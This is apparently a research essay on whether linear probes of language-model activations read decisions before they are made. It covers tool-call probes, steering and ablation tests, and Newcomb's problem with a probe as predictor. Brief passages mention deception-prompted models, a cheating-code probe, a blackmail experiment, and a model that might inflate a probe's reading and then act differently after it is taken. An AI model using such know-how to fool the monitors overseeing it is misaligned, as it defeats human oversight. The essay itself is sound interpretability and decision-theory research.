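Good transfer also can't rule out a prompt feature that predicts the same choice across benchmarks, such as the lack of a suitable tool in the "Baby Shark" example. A probe that detects this feature will work on many benchmarks, whether or not the model uses the feature to make its choice.

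### Comparing similar cases

A researcher can also look for pairs of cases that are alike except for the choice, instead of changing the prompts. Sarfati did this after finding that a probe's apparent success was misleading. In his first set of coding sessions, the agent had both an editing tool and a command line, and the probe predicted file changes with an AUROC of 0.981. But 561 of the 579 changes used the editing tool. Predicting changes from the agent's next tool alone gave an AUROC of 0.959, so the probe had mostly learned to predict the choice of tool.

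He removed the editing tool and collected new sessions. He then paired each command that changed an existing file with a harmless command of the same type, such as another Python script, from a similar stage of a different session. On 350 matched commands from code repositories not used to train the probe, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986. A classifier given only the stage of the session, the prompt length and whether the model had written any reasoning reached 0.576.

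The errors suggest that the probe was reading a plan to edit. Most of the five false alarms were edits that the model attempted but that failed, and the probe also flagged 24 of 40 commands that edited files the model had created. But the paired commands came from different conversations. One might come after the model found the bug and the other after a search that found nothing, and the matching wouldn't remove that difference. The probe also read the activations immediately before the model wrote the command, so the result is little evidence of how early the plan exists.

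Researchers can also change one part of a prompt and check whether the probe's output and the model's answer change together. Sarfati and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model on questions that came with news articles. They removed a single article in 1,303 comparisons and inserted a fake one in another 489. For each change, they compared the shift in the probability the model stated for its forecast with the shift in the output of a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would be correct. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases.

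The probe also detected some changes that the written reasoning didn't reveal. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between runs. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107.

This is good evidence that the probe's score wasn't simply derived from the explanation, but it doesn't rule out features of the prompt, because the prompt had changed. Suppose the probe had learned only to measure how well the articles support an answer. Removing a useful article would then lower both the probe's score and the model's confidence, even if the probe had no access to the model's own assessment of the evidence.

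### One prompt, several outcomes

Running the same prompt many times keeps every feature of the prompt constant. If the model calls a tool in some runs but not others, a probe that separates these runs can't be relying on the prompt's topic, its difficulty or whether it needs a tool. The comparison has to stay within each prompt, because if a researcher pools runs from many prompts, the probe can again score well by learning which prompts usually lead to a call.

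The blackmail experiment compared continuations of one prompt. With this design, a researcher can only test readings taken after the first sampled token. Kortukov and colleagues also compared continuations of one prompt when they used a probe to choose between candidate sentences.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies a similar idea to refusals. The researchers used three models that sometimes complied and sometimes refused under random sampling, and took activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the response. Linear probes could predict the outcome in some of the models. The signal was much weaker in Mistral-7B, but that result is hard to interpret because one outcome was also much more common there. By the tenth token a model may already have written an apology, so a probe there should be compared with a text baseline given the same ten tokens.

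Many prompts are useless for this design because they nearly always lead to the same outcome. Ri and colleagues generated eight continuations from the same opening and found that refusals varied far less than coin tosses would. Turning the reasoning on or off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Prompts with varying outcomes are likely to be borderline cases, and a probe that works on them may behave differently on the rest.

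*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a way to measure how much of the variation in refusal arises during the reasoning. The researchers generate five pieces of reasoning for each prompt, then five final responses from each piece. Suppose three of the five pieces always lead to refusal and the other two always lead to compliance. The refusal rate for the prompt is then 60%, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance given any one piece of reasoning is zero, so all the variation comes from the reasoning. But if the outcome never varies, it may have been fixed before the reasoning began, or the reasoning may reach the same conclusion every time.

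These experiments also require specifying what a probe is supposed to predict. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates properties of the current run from the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs. Estimating the odds of a tool call might help a predictor, but it is different from detecting a choice the model has already made.

### One prompt, differently trained models

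A researcher who holds the prompt fixed has to change the model to test a probe applied before the first token. This corresponds to changing an agent's decision procedure while keeping her input the same.

A researcher could take two copies of one model and train one to call a tool on half of a set of prompts and the other to call it on the other half. Each prompt then appears once with a call and once without. A score that depends only on the prompt is the same in both cases, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A score that depends only on which copy is running also has an AUROC of 0.5, since each copy calls the tool half the time. To exceed 0.5, a probe must respond to how a particular copy treats a particular prompt.

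None of these studies ran that experiment. *Why2Speak* comes closest, because it also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately whether to speak. At the end of the prompt, a probe predicted this version's choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.664 for the version that reasons first. The word classifiers scored almost the same for both, at 0.621 and 0.631. Differences in the prompts' wording therefore can't explain why training made the choice so much easier to predict at that point.

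But the researchers trained a separate probe for each version, so they didn't test whether a single probe would follow a change in the model's choices. The two versions also ran in different modes. The directly trained one was about to output a single token for "speak" or "stay silent", so its probe may have been detecting that upcoming token.

Mishra and colleagues gave identical prompts to two unrelated models. Qwen was sensitive to the irrelevant detail in 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 32, with only 25 in common. A classifier that sees only the text must make the same prediction for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them in each of the 52 families where they differ. It can therefore be right about at most 228 of the 280 combinations of model and family, or 81%. In principle a probe could exceed that limit, because it reads each model's own activations. But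 the activations of unrelated models aren't directly comparable, so each model would need its own probe, and each probe could still rely on features of the prompt that correlate with sensitivity in that model.

Two copies of the same model avoid this problem if the additional training is light. Heavier training could rearrange the activations so much that an accurate probe stops working, as may have happened to Donnelly and colleagues. If a probe failed on the retrained copies, the researcher would have to check whether it could still detect something the training shouldn't have affected, such as the topic of the prompt.

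## Showing that the model uses what the probe reads

If someone forged a new nationality in an agent's passport, a predictor that relies on nationality would change its forecast, but the agent's choice would stay the same. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by editing the activations that a probe reads, letting the model continue, and checking whether its choice changes along with the probe's prediction.

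Changing the activations that a probe reads may well leave the model's choice the same, because later layers respond to some combinations of activations and ignore others. Suppose two activations, a and b, are both +1 before the model calls a tool and −1 before it answers directly, but the later layers depend only on a. A probe that reads only b is always right. Changing b would change the probe's prediction but not the model's choice, which flips only when a changes.

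Researchers edit activations in several ways. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h, giving h + αv. Ablation removes part of the activations, such as their component along one direction. Activation patching copies the activations at one layer and position from one run into another run with a different prompt. If the copied activations contain a plan that the model uses, the second run should follow that plan.

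### Swapping a rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used activation patching on models completing rhyming couplets. The second line has to end in a rhyme about eight tokens after the line break, so a model might choose the rhyme in advance. Probes could often read the rhyme at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

In one of their swaps, the researchers run the model on "She felt a sudden sense of fear" and save its activations at "fear" after layer 1. They then run it on the same line with "fright" in place of "fear", overwrite the layer 1 activations at "fright" with the saved ones, and let the model continue. It writes "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though the prompt in this run says "fright".

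The model has done so little processing by layer 1 that this swap is close to editing the word itself. A swap at the line break is more informative, because the token there is the same in both runs and any difference must come from the model's computation. Ma and Rui tried this on 14 models from three families. It reliably changed the rhyme in only one, Gemma-3-27B, where swapping at the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the rate stayed near zero at every layer, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Those models still took the rhyme from the rhyme word itself, so the probe was reading a copy that they had made but didn't use.

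Disruption alone doesn't explain the successful swaps. When the researchers overwrote the activations at the rhyme word with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence, the models almost never produced the new rhyme. The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates between 40% and 90%.

### Deleting the features a probe weights most

A probe can also respond to many things at once, even if the model uses only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on subjects such as cities and inventors, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". Their probe read the activations at the end of the prompt and detected almost perfectly whether the statement was true, but the model often gave a different answer.

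The researchers split the activations into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of features, few of which are active at once:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

The autoencoder had 16,384 features. The probe's score w · h is roughly Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ), where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. The size of w · dᵢ therefore measures how heavily the probe weights feature i, and the researchers ranked the features by this size.

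They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's output was to each one. Let M be the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", before it turns scores into probabilities. For each feature, they averaged the size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, which is how fast M changes as the feature becomes more active.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. That is far more than chance would produce, but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

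The researchers then deleted sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. But deleting probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as deleting shared ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions hadn't simply broken it.

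The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

Another comparison used sets of 16 features and, for reference, the whole probe direction:

| What the researchers deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
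|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features chosen by probe weight and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the sensitivity list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Neither list works well alone, probably because neither the probe's weights nor the sensitivity measure accounts for how active each feature is. Deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. When the researchers combined the probe's weights with how active each feature was, 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as the whole direction.

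The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. This probe's direction affects the model's answers, but the features the probe weights most are a poor guide to which features affect those answers. Deleting the whole direction also left about 82% of answers unchanged. The model may have other ways to reach the same answer, or it may simply tend to answer "True". In one test, it answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before any deletion.

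That preference also affects how to interpret the direction of the flips. In the same test, deleting shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features carry a signal for "True". They may be right, but the model had given only 90 "False" answers. The deletion flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller contrast than 86 to 4.

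The method also depends on how much of the probe's signal the autoencoder preserves. For another probe, which detects code written to cheat a test, the autoencoder preserved only 26%. As a result, deleting features barely affected the original probe, and the researchers couldn't use the method to find out what that probe was reading.

### Steering tool calls and answers

The early probes for tool calls raised the question of whether the model's choice depends on the state they read. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along the difference between the average activations just before the reasoning in runs with a tool call and in runs without one. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates for the strongest push they tried, with 100 examples per cell:

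| | When2Call: calls prevented | When2Call: calls induced | BFCL: calls prevented | BFCL: calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size. It flipped no decisions at all.

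The request to play "Baby Shark" was one of the examples that flipped. Under steering, the model still described its only tool as a volume control, but then gave reasons for using it and set the volume to 100.

The control shows that the direction matters, but it is hard to conclude that the push changed a decision the model had already made. Adding the difference once would turn the average state when no call follows into the average state when a call follows. The strongest pushes were 12 times that size, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its response. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first, which suggests that much of the effect built up during the reasoning.

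The researchers also steered along a different direction from the probe's, using the difference between the two groups' averages instead of the direction found by logistic regression. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the best direction for telling two groups apart generally isn't the one along which their averages differ. In the example with a and b, the difference between averages includes both activations, so steering along it would flip the choice even if the probe read only b.

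This last problem doesn't affect the work on yes-or-no answers, which used the same direction for reading and steering. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report in their conference abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases. As a control, they used a random vector of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction.

If a push left a model guessing on a yes-or-no question, its answer would flip 50% of the time, and the random vectors approached that rate as they grew stronger. Comparing the probe's direction with these control vectors is therefore more informative than the 50% figure. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors throughout, most clearly in the two largest models, where random pushes had little effect.

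Cox and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning under steering was too coherent for the flips to be mere confusion. In one response, the model said that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the conclusion that followed. Such responses look purposeful, but when a language model classified 200 flipped responses, it found only 47 that argued validly from a false premise. Another 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

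The steering also continued through the tokens where the model stated its answer, so part of its effect may have been on the choice of those words. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, steering did barely better than the random control, even on anachronism questions, where the early probe worked well.

### Switching from one tool to another

A smaller push can change which tool a model calls. In the revised version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report switching rates of 56% to 78% across eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They count a switch only if the model writes the full name of the target tool. An early abstract of the paper reported rates of 77% to 100%.

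They averaged the activations for two or three requests per tool, took the difference between two tools' averages, multiplied it by 0.7 and added it once, at the last token of the prompt. The added vector was about as large as the differences that occur naturally between requests. Without it, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of cases. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool for at most 3 of 210 pairs.

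The main results come from pushes at the last layer, where a push can only change the scores for the next token. The push might have made the first part of the tool's name more likely without affecting any earlier preference between tools. To check this, Wu and colleagues built a vector that raises only the score for that first part. At the last layer, this vector worked at least as well as the original push. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, the original push worked better. At the best layers, it kept at least 92% of its switches when they removed the part that raises the name's score. Some of the preference for a tool therefore seems to exist before the model prepares its output.

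The push couldn't switch a model between sending an email and sending a message, two actions whose average activations were nearly parallel. On one list of real tools, it moved the model to the right subject area but not to the intended tool within it. The push may therefore have changed the apparent topic of the request more than the choice of tool. But topic can't fully explain the results, because the push switched 52% of pairs in one model and 44% in another when every tool concerned air travel.

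### Errors that steering doesn't correct

Sometimes a probe works but steering has no visible effect. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when seven models would answer trivia questions wrongly. The probes were better than chance, though not very accurate. They then pushed the models' activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

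They offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without helping to produce them, or a push at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention. A simpler possibility is that the model never learned the facts it needed. They counted a success only if the model gave the correct answer, and a push can't supply a missing fact. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the seven models, answered only 13% of the questions correctly before any push.

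A correction rate of exactly zero is also odd. Roy and colleagues got the same result when the models sampled their answers at random, although a few wrong answers ought to become right by luck. It would help to know how often the push changed the answer at all.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) measures something closer to a choice, namely whether a model answers truthfully. A linear readout recovered the truth perfectly from the activations, but in one trained model, small pushes along the readout's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each strength. The pushes were less than a tenth of the activations' typical length, so larger ones might have worked.

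Steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the model uses the information the probe reads, because the probe may put much of its weight on activations that barely affect the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers confined probes to directions that strongly affect the output. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

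### When a push creates the cause

Changing a model's choice by steering doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses what the probe reads. Strong steering may cause the choice through a process that wasn't operating before. Similarly, enough alcohol will change many people's decisions, but that doesn't mean alcohol played a part in the decisions they made sober.

This can happen even with a small edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates it with a network that has three internal numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1. h₁ copies x, but nothing later depends on it. h₂ can affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs. h₃ also copies x, and the output depends on it. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so in normal runs it equals x.

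Suppose we take a run with x = −1 and replace the part of its activations that lies along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ with the same part from a run with x = 1. This adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂, so the output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, as it would if x had changed. A probe along the same diagonal would also predict the output perfectly, because h₁ + h₂ equals x. The direction passes both the patching test and the probing test, even though the output in normal runs comes entirely from h₃.

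Copying h₁ and h₂ in full would expose the mistake, because h₂ is 0 in both runs, so the output would stay at −1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a similar case in a real language model. Swapping a layer's output along one direction reduced the model's preference between two answers by 46.7%, but swapping the whole output changed it by only 8%. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers still disagree about how common such cases are.

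Edits can also move activations outside the range the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of editing methods do this. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can activate pathways that normal inputs never reach. This risk seems especially high for the strongest pushes on tool calls.

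Even if a push is of natural size and works through pathways the model normally uses, it may directly change an input to the decision rather than the decision itself. Telling an agent that the transparent box is empty might persuade her to take only the opaque one, but it would do so by changing a belief her choice depends on. Suppose a probe for tool calls reads whether any available tool fits the request. Pushing the model towards "a tool fits" could make it call one, much as adding a suitable tool to the prompt would. Steering would then show that the model uses the feature, but not that it had already decided to call a tool.

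### What stronger evidence would look like

Researchers could base the size of a push on the effect of a real change to the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for models that control robots. It sizes the push so that the probe's reading matches the value it should have after a specified change to the input, then compares the steered actions with those the model takes after the real change. For tool calls, a researcher could add a suitable tool to the prompt, measure how far the probe's reading moves, and push an unmodified run by the same amount. A push of natural size can still mislead, as it can in the three-number network, so she should also compare its effect with that of swapping the whole state.

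She would also need to check what else the push changes. Comparing it with random vectors rules out general disruption, but doesn't show whether the push changed the decision itself or a belief that leads to it. After steering, she could ask the model whether the volume control can play a song. If it now answers yes, the push has probably changed what the model believes about the tool. If the model still describes the tools accurately and only its choice changes, the push more likely acted on something close to the decision.

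Pushing and deleting also test different claims. If a push produces a tool call, the state it creates is sufficient for the call in those conditions, whereas the state is necessary if deleting it prevents calls that the model would otherwise make. The work on tool calls and yes-or-no answers relied on pushes. Some were pushes away from the original choice, which can create a new reason not to call a tool without removing the old reason to call one. Deletion can also mislead because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, another feature might compensate for the missing one in different conditions.

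Finally, researchers would have to trace how the state leads to the choice. Ma and Rui did part of this for Gemma-3-27B. Around layer 30, swapping the state at the rhyme word stops changing the rhyme, and swapping it at the line break starts to change it. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they swapped the whole state at the line break. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

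This explains how the plan reaches the line break but not how the model uses it to end the next line. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the plan might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially. The loss of influence at the rhyme word makes that less likely, because the model must then get the rhyme from somewhere else.

Tracing a tool call would be harder, because hundreds of tokens of reasoning can separate the early state from the call. A researcher could steer the model only at the last token of the prompt, by an amount within the normal range of its activations, and let it generate the rest without steering. If the choice changed, she could find the first sentence of reasoning that differed from the unsteered run, and test whether inserting that sentence into an unsteered run is enough to change the choice.

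## Whether reading a decision partway through counts as modelling the agent

A probe could act as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a language model reads a prompt about the two boxes and reasons for several hundred tokens before it answers. At some point a probe reads its activations, and an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the probe forecasts one-boxing. Nothing the model computes after that can change the contents. The model has full information about the set-up except the forecast, has the goal of maximising the payout, and assigns zero probability to being in a simulation.

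What it should do depends on what the probe reads. In the first three rows of this table the model still has to choose after the reading, while in the last row it has already chosen:

| What the probe reads | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of the prompt | Both boxes | Both if the model knows the feature and how the probe responds to it, otherwise one | Both boxes |
| An inclination that later reasoning may overturn | Both boxes | Both if the model is almost certain which way it leaned, otherwise one | One if the inclination depends even slightly on how the model reasons, otherwise both |
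| An intermediate step that the choice depends on | Both boxes | One, unless the model knows how the step came out | One box |
| A finished choice | One box | One box | One box |

CDT recommends taking both boxes in the first three rows because nothing the model does after the probe takes its reading can affect what is in the opaque box. EDT's and FDT's recommendations vary more.

### A feature of the prompt

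Suppose the probe responds to whether the prompt presents the boxes as a game show or as a philosophy exercise, because the model one-boxed more often in the game-show training examples. Unlike a person, who may not know her own brain volume, the model can see the whole prompt. If it also knows which feature the probe uses, and how, it can work out the forecast before it chooses, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If it doesn't know which feature matters, one-boxing is still evidence that the prompt is a kind that leads to one-boxing, so EDT recommends taking one box if the probe is accurate enough.

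Under FDT, the model supposes that its reasoning comes out differently while the prompt stays the same. The forecast would also stay the same, so the model should take both boxes.

### An inclination that later reasoning may overturn

A model may lean towards one box early in its reasoning and still end up taking both. Neal describes human participants in a similar position. Half of them decide to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but can't foresee how each random choice comes out, is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. A participant who knows that she settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected her to take one box. The million is there whatever she does, so under EDT she should take both. A language model that samples its tokens at random would be in the same position if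 its early activations set the odds and it knew those odds.

This is the tickle defence again, with the inclination in place of the craving, and it requires the model to know which way it leaned. It turns out to require a great deal of self-knowledge. Suppose the model guesses its own inclination and is right with probability s, whatever it goes on to choose. If it guesses that it leaned towards one box, its probabilities for a full box are:

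P(full | one box) = 0.8s / (0.8s + 0.2(1 − s))

P(full | both boxes) = 0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8(1 − s))

The advantage of one-boxing under EDT is $1,000,000 times the difference between these, minus $1,000:

| How often the model is right about its inclination | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | $599,000 |
| 90% | $280,000 |
| 99% | $35,000 |
| 99.9% | $2,700 |
| 99.99% | −$600 |

The defence therefore works only if the model is right about its inclination more than about 99.97% of the time. If the large prize were ten times the small one, 97% would be enough.

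It is doubtful that a language model has this kind of access. Its attention mechanism lets later tokens draw on earlier activations, including the information a probe reads. But most of the models that wrote rhyming couplets didn't use the readable copy of the rhyme they carried. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model has access to its earlier inclination. The model might write "my first instinct is to take one box", but that sentence could be wrong, and writing it could strengthen the inclination. An experimenter could estimate s by comparing such statements with the probe's readings on the same runs, if she had already established that the probe reads the inclination.

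People may not have enough access to their own desires either. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, describes a gene that causes cancer and, independently, a desire to smoke so strong that everyone with the gene smokes. Other people have a weak desire at most. An agent without the gene who can't tell how strong her desire is would learn by abstaining that she doesn't have it. So EDT recommends that she abstain, even though smoking does no harm. A model would be in a similar position if some inclinations always determined its choice and it couldn't detect them in advance. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the tickle defence does work for some ways of deliberating, though he calls his proposal modest.

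Ahmed has another argument that seems to need less self-knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that smoking would be bad news, and that if she abstains it will be for this reason. Then abstaining is evidence only that she follows EDT, not that she lacks the lesion, so smoking wasn't bad news after all. Similarly, a model that one-boxes purely because one-boxing is good news might learn nothing from its choice about its earlier inclination. Schwarz replies that his smoker doesn't know whether smoking is bad news for her, because she doesn't know whether she has the overwhelming desire. Ahmed's argument also fits poorly with a model whose final choice follows its inclination 80% of the time, since the inclination must then be influencing the reasoning behind the choice.

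FDT's recommendation depends on where the inclination comes from. If the model leans towards one box only because the phrase "one box" was common in its training text, reaching a different conclusion wouldn't have changed the inclination, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the inclination is instead an early result of the same considerations that settle the choice, a different conclusion would often have come with a different inclination. With the standard payoffs, FDT favours one box if this would happen in more than one in a thousand cases.

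An FDT agent might do better still by leaning towards one box until the probe has taken its reading and then taking both, for $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist who knew about the probe in advance would like to do the same. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) discusses the difficulty with this plan using Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her feel awful for a few hours and then wear off. A "cerebroscope" checks whether she has the intention, and she gets the money even if she never drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and since she knows this in advance, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to.

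The probe resembles the cerebroscope. A model that plans to take both boxes is not really inclined to take one, and a good enough probe would detect the plan. But a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of activations, and a model might be able to raise that sum without having the inclination that usually goes with it.

### One step of a longer computation

Suppose an agent works out the two calculators' sum, 6288 + 1048, by hand. She starts with the right-hand column, where 8 + 8 = 16, and writes down a 6. An onlooker who sees the 6 knows that the total will be even, although three columns remain. If she has resolved to take one box when the total is even, the onlooker can already predict her choice with certainty. But if she will take one box when the total is above 7,000, the 6 hardly helps the onlooker predict her choice.

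The onlooker reads one digit and knows what follows from it, but she has no representation of addition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor that forecasts from a representation of the agent, a kind of "twin" in the predictor's mind. A probe, like the onlooker, has no such representation. Its few thousand coefficients don't describe how the model gets from the prompt to an answer, and it can't forecast anything unless the model itself is running. By their description, reading one step of a function doesn't amount to representing the function.

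FDT doesn't need the probe to represent the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares also count ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator displays. A probe that reads an intermediate step is like a scribe who copies one line of the working. What the scribe copies depends on the calculation even if the scribe doesn't understand it, and the probe's reading can depend on the agent's reasoning in the same way.

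What matters is whether that line would have been different if the choice had been different. Suppose the model first computes an intermediate result m from the prompt x, and then computes its choice from both:

m = g(x)

choice = h(m, x)

To reach the opposite choice, the model would have to get a different m or do something different with the same m, and the forecast would change only in the first case. Let d be the share of ways of reaching the opposite choice that involve a different m. The advantage of one-boxing under FDT is then $1,000,000 × d − $1,000, as it was for predictors that partly copy the agent's procedure. In the example about even totals, d is 1, because an odd total would need a different last digit. In the example about totals above 7,000, d is close to 0. As before, d has a definite value only if there is a fact about how else the reasoning might have gone.

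A probe could read a genuine step in the model's reasoning and still predict the choice poorly, because the choice depends mostly on later steps. In Newcomb's problem, a model deciding whether to take one box or two might first settle whether the predictor is reliable, and then whether reliability matters. Two models could agree on the first question and disagree on the second, and a probe that read only the first answer would predict the same choice for both.

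EDT's recommendation depends on what information about the step the model includes. Ahmed's argument about two prisoners who deliberate alike seems to support one-boxing here, because a prisoner who knows her inclination halfway through deliberating still learns something about the other prisoner from how her own deliberation ends.

The argument works for a twin but not for a probe that stops halfway. The twin completes the deliberation, so its choice also reflects the second half, while the probe's forecast reflects only the state it read. If the model knows how the step came out and how the probe responds to it, it can infer the forecast, and how its reasoning ends is no further evidence about the box. Under EDT it should then take both boxes.

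This makes the case unstable for a model that follows EDT and knows itself well. If the model takes both boxes however the step comes out, its choice no longer depends on the step. A probe trained on earlier runs, before the model reasoned this way, would start to fail. The probe can keep working on such a model only if the model can't tell what the probe has read. This may be common, since much of what a model computes never appears in its written reasoning.

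FDT recommends one-boxing even if the model knows that the step favoured one-boxing and the box is therefore full. This is because FDT evaluates two-boxing by supposing that the model's procedure outputs it, in which case the step would usually have come out differently and the box would be empty. FDT gives the same advice to an agent who can see into both boxes, and people who reject the advice in that case will also reject it here.

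### A finished choice, and when a decision happens

If the probe reads the model's activations after the model has decided, the disagreement goes away. The decision causes those activations, which determine whether the experimenter fills the box. So deciding to take one box helps put the million there, which gives a causal decision theorist an ordinary reason to one-box.

CDT recommends taking both boxes whenever the prediction doesn't depend causally on the choice. As Spohn points out, the order of events doesn't itself matter. Placing the prediction in the past just makes it obvious that the choice doesn't influence it.

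Spohn argues that the original Newcomb problem also has a decision that comes before the prediction. Eells had explained the predictor's success by an unknown earlier factor that causes the prediction and also shapes the agent's decision. An agent who knows her own decision then learns nothing more about the prediction by acting on it, and should take both boxes. In Spohn's version, the decision itself is the common cause, since it leads to the act and the predictor detects it and fills the box accordingly. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to think that complaining about the predictor rewarding irrationality was self-pitying.

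Spohn illustrates the change by altering the smoking lesion problem so that the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. A smoker would then be better off without the desire, and Spohn thinks a rational person would neither have it nor smoke. In the original problem he still recommends smoking. His advice in both cases follows from what causes what, so he still considers himself a causal decision theorist. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to him with a different model that adds non-causal knowledge to the causal diagram, and it also recommends taking one box.

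People often first hear about the boxes when they are standing in front of them, which is a problem for Spohn's account. Spohn answers that such a person may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment to her. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The toxin puzzle doesn't raise the same problem, because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

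Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to quite a different conclusion. He defines the problem to allow for this, giving participants ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Earlier thinking could influence the prediction, and CDT might then no longer recommend taking both boxes.

Neal seems right about the standard problem. Someone who spends an hour in front of the boxes and changes her mind twice wasn't committed all along to the view she ends up with. Spohn could say that she was committed to whatever her reasoning would eventually support. But that is only a fact about how her reasoning would go, and a predictor would have to work through that reasoning to discover it. Observing her general consistency, as Spohn suggests, would hardly be enough.

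A language model at a temperature of 0 still has to compute its answer, even though the prompt and the weights determine that answer from the start, which may make the model look like a better example of Spohn's view. In the experiment where a model worked out whether a sum was even, its preference between "yes" and "no" switched about four times per run on average, so it is hard to describe that model as having decided before it began. Neal likewise says that participants' freedom to reconsider doesn't require indeterminism.

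His objection also applies to a probe that takes its reading halfway through the model's reasoning. Only the first half of that reasoning can causally influence the forecast. A causal decision theorist would therefore advise the model, before the reading, to reason its way into a state the probe will classify as one-boxing and, after it, to take both boxes. The toxin puzzle explains why the model may be unable to follow both pieces of advice.

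### Half a second before the choice

In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), the philosopher Peter Slezak proposed taking a reading very late, using the "readiness potential", electrical activity in the brain that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to move. Electrodes on the scalp would detect this activity, and a computer would use it to fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the person consciously made her choice. Slezak again calls for an experiment that would be easy to carry out in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013).

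Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. Nobody could reconsider the arguments in that time. If the brain activity is already the start of the decision, the computer is reading something close to a finished choice, and CDT can recommend taking one box. If the person can still cancel the movement, the computer is reading an inclination, but she has very little time to overturn it. Neuroscientists disagree about how early a person commits to a movement, so it isn't clear which description is right.

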